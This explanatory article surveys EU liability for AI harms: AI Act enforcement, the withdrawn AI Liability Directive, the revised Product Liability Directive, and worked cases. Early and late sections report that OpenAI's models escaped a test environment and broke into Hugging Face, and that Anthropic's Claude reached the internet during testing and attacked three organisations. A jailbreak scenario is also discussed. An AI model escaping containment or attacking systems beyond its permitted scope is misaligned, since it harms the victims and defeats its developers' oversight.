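People can complain to the authorities or go to court to enforce the ban, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission also used the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms, to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services.

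### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first enforcement cases against model providers may concern OpenAI and Anthropic. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October.

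As of 6 December the Commission had not opened a formal investigation. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings could begin in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies.

In these incidents, the companies' own agents did the hacking during the companies' own tests, with no customers involved, so a fine for either incident would punish a company for how it handled its own models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said the requests also covered "monitoring how models are used". But nothing public suggests that the Commission accuses either company of failing to stop misuse by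 a customer.

The Act also may not cover the incidents at all. Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that lawyers dispute its reach. The Act exempts research, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market. But Article 55 expressly includes risks that stem from a model's development. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

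## Who can be made to pay when someone is harmed?

Fines under the AI Act do not go to victims, so anyone who wants compensation has to rely on other laws. Under recital 9 of the Act, the rights and remedies that EU law gives people harmed by AI, including compensation for defective products, "remain unaffected and fully applicable".

Article 110 adds the Act to the list of laws whose breach allows approved consumer organisations to bring a collective action. If a chatbot's provider broke the Act and thousands of users suffered the same harm, one organisation could sue for all of them. But the court can award compensation only where EU or national law already provides for it, so Article 110 only makes existing claims easier to bring. It also covers only consumers, which excludes companies and probably job applicants.

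### Fault under national law

Every member state has general rules that make people pay for harm they cause through their own fault. A breach of the AI Act can help a victim prove fault, though how much depends on the country. French courts generally treat the breach of a legal duty as fault in itself. In Germany, section 823(2) of the Civil Code lets people claim damages if they are harmed by the breach of a law meant to protect them, but lawyers disagree about which of the Act's duties qualify.

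Those who think a breach of the Act can support a claim for compensation point to its stated aim of protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. Sceptics reply that the Act has its own enforcement system, and that lawmakers were dealing with compensation separately. The answer probably depends on the duty. An employer's duty to have a competent person oversee a recruitment tool plainly serves applicants, whereas a model provider's duty to keep documentation for the AI Office mainly serves the AI Office.

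In a similar dispute over diesel cars, Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused to treat EU approval rules for cars as protecting individual buyers. In March 2023, in a case against Mercedes-Benz, the EU's Court of Justice held that the rules do protect buyers, who must be able to obtain compensation. The EU court could reach the same conclusion about parts of the AI Act.

Even then, a victim would have to prove that the breach caused the harm. That can be very difficult when the evidence is inside a company's AI system.

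### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to make such claims easier to prove. According to the European Parliament's tracking page, *AI liability directive*, the proposal would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems suspected of causing damage. It would also have created a rebuttable presumption of causation, under which the court assumes a causal link unless the defendant disproves it.

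Suppose a recruitment tool automatically rejects an applicant, and its maker never ran the age-bias test that the law required. Under the proposal, the applicant would have had to prove that the maker was at fault, that the missing test had probably influenced the tool's output, and that the output had caused the loss. The court would then have presumed the link between the missing test and the output.

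The proposal would not have made providers liable for all misuse. Victims would still have had to prove fault, except where a defendant had refused to disclose evidence. The recitals also excluded harm that a person causes after merely taking an AI system's information or advice into account. A fraudster who sends a letter written by a chatbot fits that description fairly well.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and formally did so in October. Sasdelli, in *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, attributes the decision to a lack of agreement and to calls for simpler digital rules. Parliament's internal market committee had called the directive premature and unnecessary, while Axel Voss, who led Parliament's work on it, wanted to continue. Voss argued at a hearing that a single digital market needed liability rules, and the liberal member Svenja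 Hahn replied that existing product liability and national law were enough (Euronews, 2025). Civil society groups disagreed with Hahn and, in CDT's *Open Letter to the European Commission* (2025), asked for immediate work on new rules to fill the gaps.

### Defective products

Many of the strongest claims against AI companies will come under the revised Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853 (European Parliament and Council, *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024), which replaces rules from 1985. The directive imposes strict liability, so the victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

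The directive covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text said 9 December, but Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that the EU has corrected it. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. That includes a chatbot released in 2025, unless its provider later modifies it so substantially that it counts as a new product. Lawyers used to dispute whether software was a product (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). Under the new directive, software is a product whether it runs on a customer's device or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer.

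A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, which includes some misuse, such as a machine operator losing concentration or a child using the product in ways children predictably do. A warning does not make an otherwise unsafe product safe.

Only people can claim, not companies, and only for certain kinds of harm:

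- death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, other than the product itself, that its owner does not use exclusively for work
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use for work

An injured person can also claim for financial losses caused by the injury, such as lost wages. But the directive does not cover financial loss alone, discrimination or invasion of privacy.

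Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer doesn't, the court presumes the product is defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use. A breach of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems could therefore help a victim here too. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely, and does not have to explain how the AI system works. The manufacturer can try to rebut all of these presumptions.

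A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that it never placed the product on the market, or that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. It can normally also argue that the defect arose after the sale. That defence fails if the defect comes from software the manufacturer still controls, so a laboratory that makes its chatbot dangerous through an update remains liable.

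If a firm substantially modifies someone else's product outside the original manufacturer's control and then markets it, the firm becomes liable as a manufacturer. It can avoid liability by proving that the defect was in a part it did not change. This may be hard to prove for a fine-tuned model, because fine-tuning can alter behaviour the firm did not intend to change.

### Is a model a component?

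The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the finished product. A laboratory could therefore be liable for a defective model even if the model reaches the public only through other firms' products.

A court would probably treat a commercially supplied model as a component under the directive. The directive lists AI systems as an example of software but does not mention models, and it excludes information and the content of digital files, so a laboratory could argue that a model's weights are just a file of numbers. But the directive's definition of a component covers "any item, whether tangible or intangible" that someone integrates into a product or connects to it, and the AI Act describes models as essential components of AI systems. If the product accesses the model over the internet, the model may also count as a "related service", a digital service without which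 the product could not perform one of its functions.

The directive does not apply to open-source models supplied outside any commercial activity, so a victim could sue the firm that built such a model into its product but not the model's developer. It is less clear whether this exemption covers a model that a company gives away to attract customers to its paid services.

A component maker has an extra defence. It is not liable if it proves that the defect in the finished product is attributable to that product's design or to instructions from the product's manufacturer.

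### When a third party contributes to the harm

Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability to the victim is not reduced when a defect and a third party's act together cause the harm. For instance, if a hacker exploits a security hole in an insulin pump and injures a patient, the manufacturer may owe the patient full compensation, even though the hacker committed a crime. This rule might seem to support the popular belief that model providers are liable for all downstream misuse.

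But the victim must first prove that the product was defective. Misuse does not prove this, just as a stabbing does not prove that the kitchen knife was defective.

Jailbreaks are a harder case, which the directive does not settle. If someone jailbreaks a model and uses it to wipe a stranger's family photographs, the stranger could compare the jailbreak to the hole in the insulin pump and argue that the public is entitled to expect safeguards that work. The provider could reply that the hole exposed the pump's own user to attack, whereas the jailbreak turned a working product into a criminal's tool. It could also cite recital 46, which limits reasonably foreseeable use to "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", although that recital is about presuming a defect. The stranger's case would be much stronger if the provider had omitted legally required safeguards.

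### Which countries are ready

The directive takes effect through national laws, which were due by 9 December 2026. In late summer, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished their laws (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve with drafts. Germany has since finished too, as the Bundestag passed its law on 8 October, according to Januschewsky. Austria had only a ministry draft in early December.

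If a country is late in putting the directive into national law, a victim there generally cannot rely on the directive itself in a claim against a company. Judges must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the victim may have a claim against the state for the delay.

National laws will also differ. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) reports that Finland's draft omits the defence for undiscoverable defects, which most of the other countries it compares keep. According to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026), Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from their drafts, so claimants there may have to show only that proof is difficult, not that it is excessively difficult. The firm also says it is unsettled whether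 victims in Germany can still bring a fault-based claim alongside one under the directive.

### A fraudster steals money

Suppose a fraudster uses laboratory A's chatbot to write letters that persuade a pensioner to transfer €20,000. The pensioner can sue the fraudster, but may never find him, or may find that he has spent the money.

The pensioner cannot use the Product Liability Directive against A, having lost only money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise states that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries caused by a defect, but not for lost money.

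That leaves national fault-based law. German law gives little protection against purely financial loss outside a contract, so the pensioner would probably need to show that A had broken a protective law or intentionally caused the harm. French law compensates such losses more readily, but the pensioner would still have to prove that A was at fault and that its fault led to the transfer. A could argue that the fraud would have succeeded without its chatbot. The claim would be stronger if A had known about the scam and kept serving the fraudster.

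### A health app injures its user

Firm E builds an app on A's model to help people with diabetes calculate their insulin doses. The model misplaces a decimal point, the app recommends 50 units instead of 5, and a user ends up in hospital.

The user has a good claim against E, whose app was much less safe than the public is entitled to expect. E cannot avoid that claim by blaming A or by excluding liability in the app's terms. If the model counts as a component, the user can also sue A and recover the full amount from either firm. If A is based outside the EU, its importer or authorised representative in the EU may be liable too.

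A would probably argue that its model was not defective. An occasional arithmetic error may be acceptable in a general-purpose model but not in an insulin app that has no separate check on the dose, in which case the fault would be in E's design. A's position would be weaker if it had advertised the model for calculating doses, or if the model made this error far more often than A's documentation suggested.

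Both firms might also argue that the app only gave the user bad information. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a harmful health tip did not make the Austrian newspaper that printed it a defective product. The tip was to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The argument looks weaker for an app designed to calculate doses, but courts will have to decide how to distinguish software from information.

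If E has to pay, it can try to recover some of the money from A. Their contract may limit how much E can recover, but it cannot limit what the user can claim from either firm.

### An employer rejects a job applicant

In the recruitment example, employer C uses B's screening tool, which runs on A's model. If the tool marks down a 58-year-old applicant because of her age and C rejects her, she cannot use the Product Liability Directive, because it does not cover discrimination or lost earnings by themselves.

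Her best claim is against C. EU law prohibits age discrimination in recruitment, and C cannot excuse itself by saying it relied on B's software. If she can show facts that suggest discrimination, C must prove there was none. Those facts are hard to get. In 2012 the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, though a court may count an employer's complete silence against it.

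Data protection law may help her. She can ask C for the data it holds about her, and for an explanation of the logic involved if the decision was fully automated. If C harmed her by breaking data protection rules, she can also claim compensation, including for distress.

Her claims against B and A are much less certain. From December 2027, B will have to check its data for bias, and a national court might treat failing to do so as fault towards applicants. A's main duty is to give B documentation, and it would be hard to show that a gap in that documentation kept a particular person from getting a job.

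If the tool had simply overlooked her degree, she might have no claim for the lost job, because private employers are generally free to reject qualified candidates for bad reasons as long as they do not discriminate.

### The dispute over new rules

In October 2026 several members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Soares (2026) reports in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* that Brando Benifei, one of the AI Act's lead negotiators, believes fines can punish a company without compensating its victims. He said the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive had left victims struggling to prove fault and causation, particularly when AI systems act autonomously. He had earlier told Euronews (2025) that the directive was "light legislation" that could set a common minimum standard.

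In a plenary debate on 22 October, Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house, for which people would hold the manufacturer liable. She wants a liability law that also covers testing and development.

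Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who helped lead Parliament's work on the Digital Omnibus, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, said the Commission had supported the directive but that national governments had been very reluctant. He added that the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive already cover some aspects of liability.

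Under the new product rules, the maker of a defective AI system is treated much like the maker of a defective charger, which largely answers van Sparrentak's comparison. Her point about testing is harder to answer. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test in July, the victim was a company, and companies cannot claim under the Product Liability Directive. A product still in testing may also not be on the market yet. Kokalari's reply does not answer Benifei's objection about compensation.

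Reviving the withdrawn directive would make fault easier to prove, but liability would still depend on fault. *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, Andrea Bertolini's July 2025 study for Parliament's legal affairs committee, went further and proposed strict liability for high-risk systems, with a single responsible operator whom victims could sue. Such a rule might help the rejected applicant, but probably not the pensioner, because an ordinary chatbot is not a high-risk system. Stanciuc reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has floated a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.
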